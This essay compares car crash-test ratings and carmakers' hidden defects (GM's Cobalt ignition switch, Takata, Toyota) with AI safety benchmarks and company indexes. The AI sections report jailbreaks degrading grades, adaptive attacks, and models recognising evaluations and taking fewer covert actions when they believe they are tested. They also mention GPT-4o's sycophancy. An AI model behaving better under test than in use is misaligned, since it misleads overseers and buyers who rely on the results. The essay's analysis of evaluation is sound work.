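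Carmakers had asked for the delay. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, wrote to NHTSA in April 2025 that the agency had not published its procedures for the pedestrian tests and had given manufacturers less than a year to prepare. The complaints were fair, and NHTSA accepted them. But the agency pointed out that a rating scheme, unlike a legal standard, does not need most cars to pass on the first day. If only a few pass, buyers can tell those cars from the rest. NHTSA agreed to give early credit to 2026 models that passed the four new driver assistance tests, and it has since named a version of the Tesla Model Y as the first vehicle to pass them all.

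In their letter, the carmakers also raised an objection that supporters of competition would share. The new tests would be pass or fail, so a company would get no credit for going from barely adequate to excellent. NHTSA agreed that comparative grades would be better for buyers, but did not want to wait for them.

Revising a test also requires knowing where the old one falls short. IIHS could spot the small overlap problem because police and hospitals record serious crashes without needing the carmaker's consent. A tester without such records would have to guess what to test next or ask the companies.

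### Weight and the people in the other car

In a frontal crash test, the car hits a fixed barrier. This is equivalent to a head-on crash with another car of the same weight, so the frontal rating doesn't account for differences in weight between vehicles. NHTSA tells buyers to compare overall scores only between vehicles of the same class and within 250 pounds of each other in weight. A five-star small car can therefore be more dangerous for its driver than a four-star pickup truck.

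Small cars have high driver death rates on American roads. IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* ranks the Kia Rio, a very small car, highest, with 170 driver deaths per million registered vehicles per year. The Nissan Versa, another small car, had 164. These rates also reflect who drives the cars and where, so they do not measure the effect of size alone.

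Duong and Scott argue that ratings should not take weight into account, because a heavier vehicle protects its own occupants partly by putting everybody else at greater risk. In collisions between two vehicles in Texas, they found that an extra 1,000 pounds in one vehicle raised the risk of a death in the other by about 31 per cent of the average risk. Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer had earlier estimated 47 per cent in a study of older vehicles.

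If ratings did reward weight, buyers who wanted a good rating would choose heavier vehicles. That would make the roads more dangerous for people in lighter vehicles, who would then have more reason to buy heavy ones too. Duong and Scott estimate that an extra 1,000 pounds would raise demand for a vehicle by about 20 per cent through its effect on the rating alone. For every 100 pounds added to the average vehicle on the road, buyers would choose new vehicles about 7 pounds heavier. They put the immediate cost in extra deaths at about $213 million a year.

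These numbers describe a rating system that does not exist, and they rest on many assumptions about how quickly people replace their cars and how they would respond. Duong and Scott also write that award winners have a 160 per cent lower risk of a fatal crash, which is impossible because a risk can't fall by more than 100 per cent. The coefficient they use in the later calculation implies about 16 per cent, so the larger number looks like a misplaced decimal point. The error does not affect the basic argument, which is that information can help each buyer yet leave buyers as a group worse off if they use it to shift danger on to one another.

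Leaving weight out stops the ratings from encouraging this, but they still don't reward a carmaker for protecting other people. The star formula includes only the injury risks of people inside the tested car. A carmaker could make the Alder's front end less harmful to the cars it hits and gain no stars. The ratings can even encourage designs that do more harm to others. In 2008 two commenters and most carmakers told NHTSA that a faster frontal test would lead to stiffer vehicles, which could do more damage to the vehicles they hit. NHTSA shared the concern and kept the speed at 35 miles per hour. It also turned down proposals to rate how dangerous a vehicle is to others, because it knew of no data to support such a rating.

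Pedestrians are the main exception. Since 1997, Euro NCAP has tested how badly a car's front would injure them. In *The Correlation Between Pedestrian Injury Severity in Real-Life Crashes and Euro NCAP*, Strandroth, Rizzi and colleagues compared its scores with the injuries of pedestrians hit by cars. On roads with limits of up to 50 kilometres per hour, they found that the risk of at least slight permanent impairment was 17 per cent lower with medium-scoring cars than with low-scoring ones, and the reduction was larger for severe impairments. They found no significant reduction on roads with higher limits.

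A rating can therefore measure harm to outsiders if the tester decides to include it. Buyers may have little reason to pay for a softer bonnet, because it protects pedestrians rather than the people in the car. Euro NCAP addresses this by counting pedestrian protection towards the car's overall stars, so a carmaker that wants five stars has to protect pedestrians too. Buyers who look only at the stars then reward pedestrian protection even if they have never thought about it. NHTSA's planned pedestrian assessment would instead appear as a separate checkmark, which buyers who care only about the people inside the car could ignore.

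## Can AI safety be rated well enough to compete on?

AI developers can compete on safety the way carmakers do only if somebody can grade it. The closest thing AI has to a crash rating is AILuminate, a set of tests that MLCommons, a non-profit association of technology companies and academics, released in December 2024 after a trial version earlier that year. MLCommons' founder, Peter Mattson, compared AI with cars in insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). The association now cites NCAP crash-test ratings as a precedent, noting that in one large market the share of five-star cars rose from almost nothing to more than 86 per cent.

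### Hidden questions and graded answers

AILuminate tests chatbots with prompts meant to draw out dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable answers. The prompts cover 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, invasions of privacy and unqualified medical or financial advice. According to MLCommons, the official test uses 12,000 secret prompts for each language, and developers can practise on another 12,000 that are public.

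In *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a group of AI models decides whether each answer breaks the rules, and people check a small sample. MLCommons keeps the details of the models secret too, because a developer could otherwise use them to filter its chatbot's answers and get a perfect score without having a perfectly safe chatbot. Crash testers have less need for secrecy, because a carmaker that knows exactly how the barrier will hit still has to build a car that survives the impact. A chatbot developer that knew the questions could teach its chatbot to refuse those and little else.

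A system's score is the percentage of its answers that break the rules. For most grades, MLCommons compares this with a reference score, which is the worse of the scores from the two small open models that do best on the test. If the worse of those two models breaks the rules in 120 of 12,000 answers, for example, the reference score is 1 per cent.

| Grade | Requirement | Rule-breaking answers out of 12,000 |
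|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of answers | 0 to 12 |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference rate | 13 to 60 |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference rate | 61 to 179 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to under 3 times the reference rate | 180 to 359 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 360 or more |

As small open models become safer, the reference score falls and every other developer has to improve to keep its grade. NHTSA instead fixed its baseline, which is one reason cars bunched together at five stars. But with a moving reference, "Good" means only about as safe as the best small models, which may not be very safe.

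MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades 15 systems. Four are Very Good, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and eight are Good, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two are Fair, and the only Poor grade went to an older research model included as a control. None is Excellent. The models all date from 2024, so the list is little help to someone choosing between the leading models of late 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also reports grades of Good or Very Good for several leading models in ordinary use.

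Grades fall when testers try jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. In MLCommons' draft *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of 39 systems received a lower grade than for ordinary safety, six of them by two grades, and none scored above Good. On the scale shown with these results, a system could break the rules in about 23 per cent of its answers and still be graded Good. The true rate of violations may be lower, because the evaluator tends to flag harmless answers, and MLCommons warns that the evaluator's error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. Buyers can't use the results anyway, because MLCommons withheld the systems' names.

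MLCommons is also less independent of the industry than NHTSA or IIHS. Employees of Google, Meta and Nvidia helped design the benchmark, and companies that sponsored the work could choose to have their systems included. The insurers who fund IIHS lose money when cars are dangerous, whereas an AI developer gains from a generous grade. Outsiders can't inspect the official prompts or the evaluator, so a buyer has to trust MLCommons not to favour its members. The published list shows no obvious favouritism, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got a lower grade than two models from Anthropic.

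### Grading the company instead

Two better-known schemes rate developers rather than their products. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July on 37 indicators, such as whether outside experts test a model before release and whether the company protects whistleblowers. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, collected public documents and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in six areas, which were averaged into an overall grade.

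| Company | Overall grade | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | C− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | C− | D |
| xAI | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | D− |

Each expert decides how much weight to give the indicators within an area, so two experts could read the same evidence and reach different grades. The choice of indicators also reflects the institute's own views. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. NHTSA, by contrast, doesn't consider a carmaker's opinions when it awards stars.

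The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much companies disclose, so a company could earn a high score by publishing full details of a dangerous model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, including whether they disclose their training data, energy use and safety evaluations. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, but some of that fall may come from changes to the indicators, because the new edition made several of them harder to meet (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

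Both indexes partly cover incident reporting, which AILuminate does not measure. The Transparency Index gives one point for disclosing major security incidents and another for disclosing misuse, so a company that hid both could still score 98. The AI Safety Index has one indicator on how companies responded to publicly reported incidents and another on their record of reporting serious incidents to governments and peers. But the institute publishes grades only for whole areas, so Anthropic's B+ for information sharing could reflect its openness about the instructions it gives its models as much as anything it has revealed about incidents.

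A company's rating also doesn't fall because of an incident that nobody outside the company knows about. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the experts couldn't have marked OpenAI down for keeping quiet about the German wiki.

Company grades can be useful, for instance to a business choosing a long-term supplier. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the index as better suited to comparing vendors' governance than to ranking products. But company grades are closer to an inspection of a carmaker's head office than to a crash test, in which the tester buys the car, puts it through the same impact as its rivals and measures the result. Mistral came last in the AI Safety Index, yet its Mistral Large model, when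 combined with a filter on its answers, earned the same AILuminate grade as GPT-4o. Those results are well over a year apart, but a product can behave better or worse than its maker's safety practices suggest.

### Why an AI system is harder to test than a car

Without the filter, the same Mistral model was rated only Fair. A developer can therefore change a product's safety without changing the model. AILuminate's rules require any system advertised with a grade to have the same model, standing instructions and safety features as the one MLCommons tested. Ghosh and colleagues warn that a developer who breaks these rules could be permanently banned.

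Developers change their products often, and sometimes for the worse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o without changing its name, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them so readily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later admitted that it had not specifically tested for this behaviour before release. That July, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X for about 16 hours. The company blamed a change to the surrounding code, not the underlying model. An Alder's steel frame doesn't suddenly weaken, so one crash test can represent every Alder built to the same design. A chatbot rating would need repeated tests, or a reliable way to find out when the developer had changed something.

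People also use AI systems for far more purposes than any test can cover. AILuminate gives a chatbot one prompt and grades one answer, so it misses dangers that emerge over a long conversation. It also doesn't test agents, which can browse, write code and act on other computers. The incidents of 2026 mostly involved agents, and none of them would have changed an AILuminate grade. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the association is working on a reliability standard for agents.

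AI safety raters don't agree on which kinds of behaviour to test. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* (2026) gives letter grades to 17 models for their respect for human rights, support for democracy, historical accuracy and avoidance of socially harmful actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets an A and the larger Claude Opus 4.6 a B, though EuroSafeAI describes the results as preliminary. Carmakers and testers agree that the driver should survive a crash, though they have argued about which crashes matter most.

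Rare but serious failures are especially hard to measure. A tester who sees no failures in a random sample of *n* trials can be 95 per cent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A chatbot with perfect answers to all 12,000 AILuminate prompts could still fail on one in 4,000 similar requests. To show that it fails less than once in a million, the tester would need about three million trials without a failure.

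Crash testers crash a car on purpose and measure what happens to the dummies, so they don't need to find out how often it crashes. AI testers can do something similar with hostile prompts, but they have to know first which situations are dangerous. The tests run by Irregular, a security startup, weren't designed to see whether a model would break into a stranger's computer, for example.

Records of failures in use can't fill the gap yet. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that incident counts can't rank systems unless the evaluator also knows how much people used each one and under what conditions. A developer with twice as many incidents may have ten times as many users. Usually only the developer has this information, and without it the ratings are also hard to check. Teoh and Monfort could compare crash ratings with recorded deaths,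 but no similar public record shows whether systems that AILuminate rates highly cause less harm.

Tests can also be too easy to separate the best systems from one another. In a pilot test of systems that interpret images, Ghosh and colleagues found that commercial systems gave unsafe answers less than 1 per cent of the time. Some open models looked safe only because they misinterpreted the request, so a more capable version might have done worse. The researchers concluded that future tests need harder cases.

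A tester can make the prompts harder, but making them equally hard for every system is difficult. In one early study for AILuminate, a firm called PRISM Eval used software that kept adjusting its attacks in response to a model's answers. The attacks' success rate rose from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five rounds. Attacks that worked on one system often failed on another. A fixed set of prompts might therefore favour systems that happened to resist those attacks, while tailoring the attacks to each system would mean giving every system a different test.

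### Products that recognise the test

A car normally can't detect a crash test, and its frame would bend the same way if it could. Volkswagen's diesel cars, however, contained software that detected emissions tests. Regulators run these tests in a laboratory with the car's wheels on rollers, so the wheels turn but nobody steers. The software recognized a test from signals such as the steering wheel's position, the speed and the air pressure, and then switched on the full pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

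The laboratory test could not have exposed this, however accurate its instruments were. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One car exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35. More than a year after the researchers published these results, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed the software.

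AI models can also recognise tests without being programmed to. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability, known as *evaluation awareness*, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to judge how likely each one was to be a test. Given a random pair of one test and one real conversation, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would give the test the higher likelihood 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the human judges reached 92 per cent. The models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

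The study examined whether models can recognise a test when asked to. It doesn't show that they think about this unprompted or behave differently as a result. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned that they were being tested. In a covert action, a model secretly breaks a rule or withholds information that matters to its task. The models therefore looked safer in the test than they would have been in use.

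The problem had become more serious by early 2026. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 after some preliminary testing, according to the report Anthropic published with the model. The model had frequently mentioned that it might be in a test, so Apollo did not expect to learn much without a great deal more work. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also found in 2026 that models were more commonly telling tests from real use.

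The comparison with Volkswagen is imperfect because its engineers set out to deceive regulators, whereas an AI developer may have had no such aim and may be as worried as anybody when its model recognizes a test. The consequence for a buyer is much the same, though, and evaluation awareness could be harder to remove. Regulators could order Volkswagen to take out the software, but no one knows how to remove a model's general ability to notice that a situation looks artificial. That ability is closely related to others that customers pay for.

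Testers can make their tests more realistic, for example by basing them on records of real conversations. They can also check how the product behaves in ordinary use, as the West Virginia researchers did. Anyone can rent a Volkswagen and drive it, but most of the records of how people use a chatbot belong to its developer.

### Crash tests were crude at first too

Supporters of ratings can reply that crash tests also began with serious weaknesses, and that there would still be no crash ratings if the testers had waited for a complete measure of safety. NHTSA's programme did not include side impacts until the 1990s. In the early 1980s the agency crashed a dozen identical Chevrolet Citations to check how consistent its results were, and the readings from the dummies' heads varied considerably. Carmakers fiercely opposed Euro NCAP's first tests.

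A rating also only has to put products in roughly the right order for buyers to reward the better ones, even if it can't predict exactly how much harm each will do. AILuminate may already do that for the ordinary misuse of chatbots. Its evaluator makes the same kind of mistake about the tested system and the reference system, so the errors partly cancel out when MLCommons compares them. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the margin of error can still cover more than one grade. A buyer can therefore trust a difference between Poor and Very Good more than one between Good and Very Good. The same caution applies to neighbouring grades in IIHS's crash ratings.

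Evaluation awareness is a bigger threat to this defence because it can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose one agent misbehaves in 2 per cent of real tasks and another in 1.5 per cent. The first recognises half of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, so it misbehaves in only 1 per cent of all its tests. The second never recognises a test, so it misbehaves in 1.5 per cent. A buyer who relied on the results would choose the more dangerous agent, and its developer would have little commercial reason to fix it.

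Rating safety through testing works fairly well for chatbots that answer single questions, because a tester can write thousands of prompts and most failures are visible in the text. It works much less well for agents, whose failures depend on what they can access and whether their actions appear to be monitored. Most of the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 involved agents.

### Do buyers choose AI by its safety rating?

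At least one careful study has estimated how a safety award affects car sales. Nobody seems to have produced a comparable estimate for AI, and the existing evidence is indirect.

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 people about a label certifying that an AI system had passed an audit. The label increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially where the stakes were high, as in medical decisions. But the participants weren't spending money or comparing rival products with different grades, so the result has the same weakness as McCartt and Wells's survey of drivers.

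Businesses are more likely than private customers to have staff who can read a safety report, and MLCommons is trying to reach businesses. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced plans for a risk label that would present its test results in a form purchasing departments could use, with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. It also invited companies to refer to AILuminate when they assess suppliers. These efforts are meant to create demand for safety ratings and don't show that it already exists.

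Governments buy AI too, and as large customers they can make a model's behaviour a condition of purchase. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", though the order did not require a safety grade. But some buyers regard a developer's restrictions as a defect. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after it refused to let the military use its model without limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. This is one dispute about military uses, so it is weak evidence about ordinary customers.

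Insurers could put pressure on both buyers and developers of AI, as they did on carmakers through IIHS. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management instead of excluding it*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that companies with good computer security already pay less for cyber insurance and proposes similar discounts for AI. Some insurers have instead excluded AI risks from their policies. *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems* (Dawson, 2026) reports that Armilla, an AI insurer, has joined OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and others in the Appia Foundation, which is developing specifications that organisations could use to show that an AI system meets a standard. This is more hopeful, though Armilla has a commercial interest in the project. Even with specifications, insurers would still be some way from offering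 lower premiums for safer models.

Developers' responses to the Transparency Index also hint at what their customers want. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored higher than the rest and took the top three places. Business customers may be asking for more information, but four companies is a small sample, and Wan and colleagues attribute most of the differences in scores to how much each company cares about transparency. In 2024, when the researchers asked companies to prepare reports, each published new information on about 17 indicators on average. A year later, Meta's score had fallen by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta finished in the middle, which the researchers take as a sign that the largest developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but see little to gain from an excellent one.

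## Why carmakers with good ratings still hid defects

In March 2005, IIHS results made the Chevrolet Cobalt, a new small car from General Motors (GM), one of the two highest-rated small cars in America. That same month, GM engineers closed an inquiry into complaints that a driver could switch off a moving Cobalt by brushing the key with a knee, and decided to change nothing. GM did not recall the car until February 2014, and it later acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the fault may have disabled the airbags. The case suggests that competition over safety ratings does not by itself make carmakers disclose defects.

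### The Cobalt's ratings

The Cobalt's grades were good but uneven. IIHS named it a "best pick" in its frontal offset test, and Claims Journal (2005) reported that a Cobalt with optional side airbags tied with the Toyota Corolla for first place among small cars. Without those airbags, it was rated poor in the side test, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2005). The Auto Channel's *NHTSA 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt Crash Data* (2005) lists NHTSA's ratings as four stars for the driver and five for the passenger in a frontal crash, but two for the front seat in a side crash.

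GM cared about these results and defended the car without false claims. When the two-star grade came out in May 2005, a senior safety executive said the company was surprised, pointed to the better IIHS grades and called the car's structure "exceptionally good", according to The Auto Channel (2005).

### A switch that turned too easily

GM's specification required a torque of at least 15 newton-centimetres to turn the key from Run, the normal driving position, to Accessory, which cuts the engine. The supplier's early ignition switches repeatedly fell short of that torque in tests in 2001 and 2002. The engineer in charge wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" but approved it anyway. GM admitted this in a 2015 settlement, whose statement of facts is attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). The switch went into the Saturn Ion in 2002 and the Cobalt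 in 2004.

A knee or a heavy key ring could therefore turn off a moving car. The driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the module that fires the airbags also lost power.

No standard crash test would have revealed the ignition defect, because testers send a car into a barrier with the ignition on and there is only one impact. *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Front Airbag Non-Deployment* (2014), a GM slide about the recall, notes that on real roads the cars had left the road or hit something small shortly before the main impact. A jolt or a knee could turn the key, leaving the airbags without power when the car hit a tree.

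### Nine years of complaints

Customers, GM's own test drivers and motoring journalists all reported engines cutting out. In the inquiry that closed in March 2005, GM's engineers considered a stronger switch and a redesigned key, and the key would have cost less than a dollar a car. They rejected every option because none was "an acceptable business case", a phrase that came up again at a 2014 U.S. House of Representatives hearing.

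Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate the delay, thinks the engineers looked at cost because they did not realise that safety was at stake. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he told senators that the engineers "amazingly" did not understand that turning the key would disable the airbags. Other GM employees had understood this since 2001 at the latest, according to the settlement, but that knowledge did not reach the people deciding what to do about the switch.

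Ignorance only partly explains GM's failure to warn owners. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) records that in February 2005 GM sent dealers, but not owners, a notice that mentioned a possible "stall". In June GM conceded in a press statement that a driver could bump the key and cut the engine, but it told a newspaper that this was not a safety concern. Later that year it replaced the dealers' notice with a longer bulletin. A senior manager kept the word "stall" out of it because he did not want to attract NHTSA's attention, although he knew customers would use the word. Only about 430 customers received the small key insert that the bulletin recommended.

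In April 2006, the engineer who had approved the weak switch authorised a stronger one for new cars but kept the same part number. The change cost nothing and used a part that had been available in 2001, according to Fortune (2014). GM's investigators later spent years wondering why newer Cobalts did not have the problem, and the engineer told them he had made no relevant change.

People outside GM were the first to link the ignition to the airbag failures. After two teenagers died in a Cobalt in Wisconsin in October 2006, a state trooper found the ignition in the Accessory position, read GM's bulletin and worked out why the airbags had failed. Researchers at Indiana University reached the same conclusion in April 2007. CBS News reported that GM had an electronic copy of the trooper's report on file in 2007. NHTSA also asked GM about failed airbags that year but decided against a formal investigation.

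GM's own engineers did not recognize the switch defect until the spring of 2012, when they noticed at a salvage yard how easily a Cobalt's key turned. They measured the force with a fish-weighing scale from a bait shop, then confirmed the result with better equipment in May. GM took about 20 more months to tell NHTSA, although the law allowed five working days. During that time, its staff looked for an affordable repair and a complete explanation to give the agency. They also twice assured NHTSA that GM dealt with defects promptly. Meanwhile, GM's dealers sold about 800 used cars that had the switch and a GM certificate that the ignition had been checked.

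A lawsuit finally forced GM to act. A 29-year-old woman had died in a Cobalt in Georgia in 2010, and in April 2013 her family's lawyer showed the engineer X-rays that revealed an obvious difference between an early switch and a later one. Tim Murphy, who chaired the hearing published as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), said the family's investigator had "simply" taken two switches apart and compared them, which GM had not done in seven years of investigations. GM settled the case for $5 million in August 2013. It recalled the first 700,000 or so cars in February 2014, and by March the total had passed two million.

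In a 2015 agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, GM forfeited $900 million and accepted an independent monitor to review its recall process. Prosecutors charged GM with wire fraud and with concealing the defect from NHTSA, but agreed to drop the charges if it complied with the agreement for three years. They used general criminal laws because missing the five-day deadline for reporting a defect is not itself a crime. GM had earlier counted 15 deaths. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) gives 124, the figure from GM's compensation fund, which counted more kinds of crash.

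The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, told Valukas that his report amounted to "a corporate defense against criminal charges". It accused him of leaving out documents showing that senior managers knew stalling was a safety defect. In its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, the group added that GM had itself reported 2,004 death and injury claims on the recalled cars to NHTSA by 2013. Many of those claims presumably had nothing to do with the switch. Still, this is a problem for supporters of compulsory reporting, because GM had filed at least some of the relevant data and NHTSA did not spot the pattern.

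### Takata, Toyota, Honda and Hyundai

The Japanese supplier Takata made inflators, the small canisters of propellant that fill airbags. Years of heat and humidity could make the propellant burn too fast, bursting the canister and throwing metal fragments at the driver. Crash testers use new cars, whose inflators normally work. Takata admitted when it pleaded guilty in 2017 that its staff had sent carmakers false test reports from about 2000 to 2015 to hide failures. Honda began recalls in 2008 because drivers had been injured. In 2014, newspapers reported former employees' accounts of suppressed tests, and in 2015 Honda said it had found signs of manipulated data in Takata's documents.

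Takata's customers were carmakers with their own engineers, and they asked for test results and got them. The unraveling argument depends on sellers being unable to lie, but Takata lied to these well-informed buyers for about 15 years. Buyers therefore need to be able to check the evidence they demand.

Toyota's case is a better example of open safety competition, because the company was promoting its safety record while it misled the public. In November 2009 it boasted that 11 of its models had won IIHS's Top Safety Pick award for that year, more than any other manufacturer. That autumn it was also recalling millions of cars in which the floor mat could trap the accelerator. A California family had died that August in a Lexus that would not slow down, and the problem came to public attention when broadcasters across the country played a passenger's emergency call.

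Toyota assured customers that it had dealt with the "root cause". In the facts it admitted in 2014, it conceded that its own tests had shown some cars outside the recall to be just as vulnerable to trapped pedals. It also knew of a second fault, a pedal that could stick when partly pressed. Toyota had cancelled a design change for that pedal in America and told staff not to put the cancellation in writing, so that NHTSA would not find out. (NASA engineers later looked for an electronic cause of the sudden acceleration and found none.)

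Honda's failure was less dramatic and may have been largely accidental. In October 2003 it announced a programme called "Safety for Everyone", which promised more airbags and better brakes across its range. From the same year until 2014 it left 1,729 claims and notices about deaths and injuries out of its early warning reports, including eight claims that involved ruptured Takata inflators. Honda blamed data-entry mistakes, faulty computer codes and too narrow a reading of the rules. An employee noticed a discrepancy in 2011 and NHTSA raised one in 2012, but Honda did not commission an outside audit until September 2014.

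When NHTSA introduced its tougher star system in October 2010, only two cars in the first group got five stars overall, and one was the 2011 Hyundai Sonata. In some of those Sonatas, metal debris from manufacturing could block the flow of oil until the engine seized or caught fire. Hyundai recalled about 470,000 Sonatas in 2015. In 2016 a Hyundai engineer, Kim Gwang-ho, took internal documents to NHTSA to show that the company and its affiliate Kia had recalled too few cars. NHTSA concluded that the two companies had recalled more than 1.6 million vehicles too late. Kim's reward was 30 per cent of the $81 million that the companies paid immediately.

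| Company | Who exposed the problem | Main US penalties |
|---|---|---|
| GM | A lawyer and an investigator working for a victim's family | $35 million civil (2014), $900 million forfeiture (2015) |
| Takata | Injured drivers, journalists and a customer, Honda | $1 billion in criminal penalties and restitution (2017) |
| Toyota | A fatal crash and the publicity that followed, then NHTSA and prosecutors | $1.2 billion criminal (2014) |
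| Honda | An employee and NHTSA, whose warnings Honda did not follow up for years | $70 million civil (2015) |
| Hyundai and Kia | An employee | $210 million civil, part of it deferred (2020) |

The middle column lists no rivals, unless you count Honda, which competed with Takata's other customers. Another carmaker could have bought a Cobalt, taken it apart and advertised what it found, but none did. They may not have looked, or they may have expected GM to respond by doing the same to their cars.

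### What a recall costs, and when

Whether competition encourages a carmaker to recall promptly depends partly on how a recall affects its sales, its share price and its rivals. Economists have studied these effects since the 1980s but have not settled the question.

In 1985 Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman published a study of drug and car recalls, which found that a firm's shareholders lost much more than the repairs or destroyed inventory would cost, and that shareholders in rival firms lost money too. Three years later George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly corrected errors in the car data and found little evidence of significant losses for either group of shareholders. In 2016 Abhishek Borah and Gerard Tellis studied online comments about car models. They found that criticism of a recalled model spread to other models, including rivals', most strongly between brands from the same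 country. They estimated that online comments made the harm to sales about 4.5 times larger.

When a recall also hurts rivals, as in the two-firm example with a large loss of trust, they have no reason to welcome it. But the firm with the defect still has to decide when to disclose it, and the harm to rivals may affect its timing.

In *Hiding in the Herd*, Ujjal Mukherjee and colleagues studied the timing of 3,117 American car recalls over 48 years. They used a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. They found that 73 per cent of recalls came in clusters. A cluster typically began after 16 days without a recall and lasted 34 days, with an average of 7.6 recalls following the first.

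The stock market penalty for the first recall in a cluster was up to 67 per cent larger than for one that followed. The benefit of following shrinks over time, so a company with a recall ready to announce would do best to wait for a rival to announce one and then follow quickly.

The pattern could also have innocent causes. Several carmakers may buy the same faulty part, as they did from Takata. Engineers who hear about a rival's brakes may check their own, as Amodei wants AI developers to do after someone else's failure. The clusters and share prices show that carmakers can benefit from waiting, but they don't show how many managers held back a recall that was ready. GM's case is suggestive because its staff put off a decision several times in late 2013, but the reasons they recorded were about parts and repairs, not other companies' news.

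Outsiders usually can't measure the delay, because the history that carmakers file with a recall notice doesn't have to state when they became aware of the defect. Kaitlin Wowak, one of Mukherjee's co-authors, pointed this out in the University of Notre Dame's *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*, which adds that American rules for medical products require more. Her colleague George Ball wants NHTSA to make the date "a searchable and publicly available data field", according to the Kelley School of Business. Companies would still choose which date to report, and GM's staff would have had several possible dates.

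### Did competition cause the concealment?

A critic of open safety competition can argue that these firms hid defects because they marketed their cars as safe. A company with a reputation for safe cars has more to lose from an admission than one buyers already distrust. Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022), who study how carmakers time recalls, observe that bad publicity and lost sales can make manufacturers reluctant to act. Toyota, the best example, had awards to defend and made its false assurances to customers while its reputation for safety was under attack.

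On the other reading, costs, poor communication and fear of lawsuits explain the concealment, and it would have happened even if nobody had ever published a crash rating. This fits most of what we know about GM. The 2005 documents cover tooling, piece prices and delays. The people who knew how the airbags worked did not make the decisions about the switch, and each committee could treat the problem as somebody else's. By 2012, when GM staff did know that the switch could kill, the company had stopped making the Cobalt, so the car's star ratings could no longer help sell new ones. GM still had a brand to protect, as companies do in industries without ratings.

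The cost explanation is also puzzling. The estimate on the slide about the recall was between $14.2 million and $37.7 million for 709,741 cars, or roughly $20 to $53 each, a small fraction of the $900 million GM later forfeited. A company that compared the two sums and had any real fear of getting caught would have recalled the cars. GM's engineers were comparing the price of a part with their own budget, and nobody showed them the cost of the lawsuits.

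Lawsuits could both keep defects hidden and expose them. Insurance Journal (2014) reports that GM's lawyers failed to heed warnings that the company could face punitive damages. Those warnings gave GM a reason to settle individual cases before a jury heard them, and a settlement usually ends the plaintiff's search for documents. But a lawsuit also exposed the second switch, through questions that no car buyer could have compelled GM to answer.

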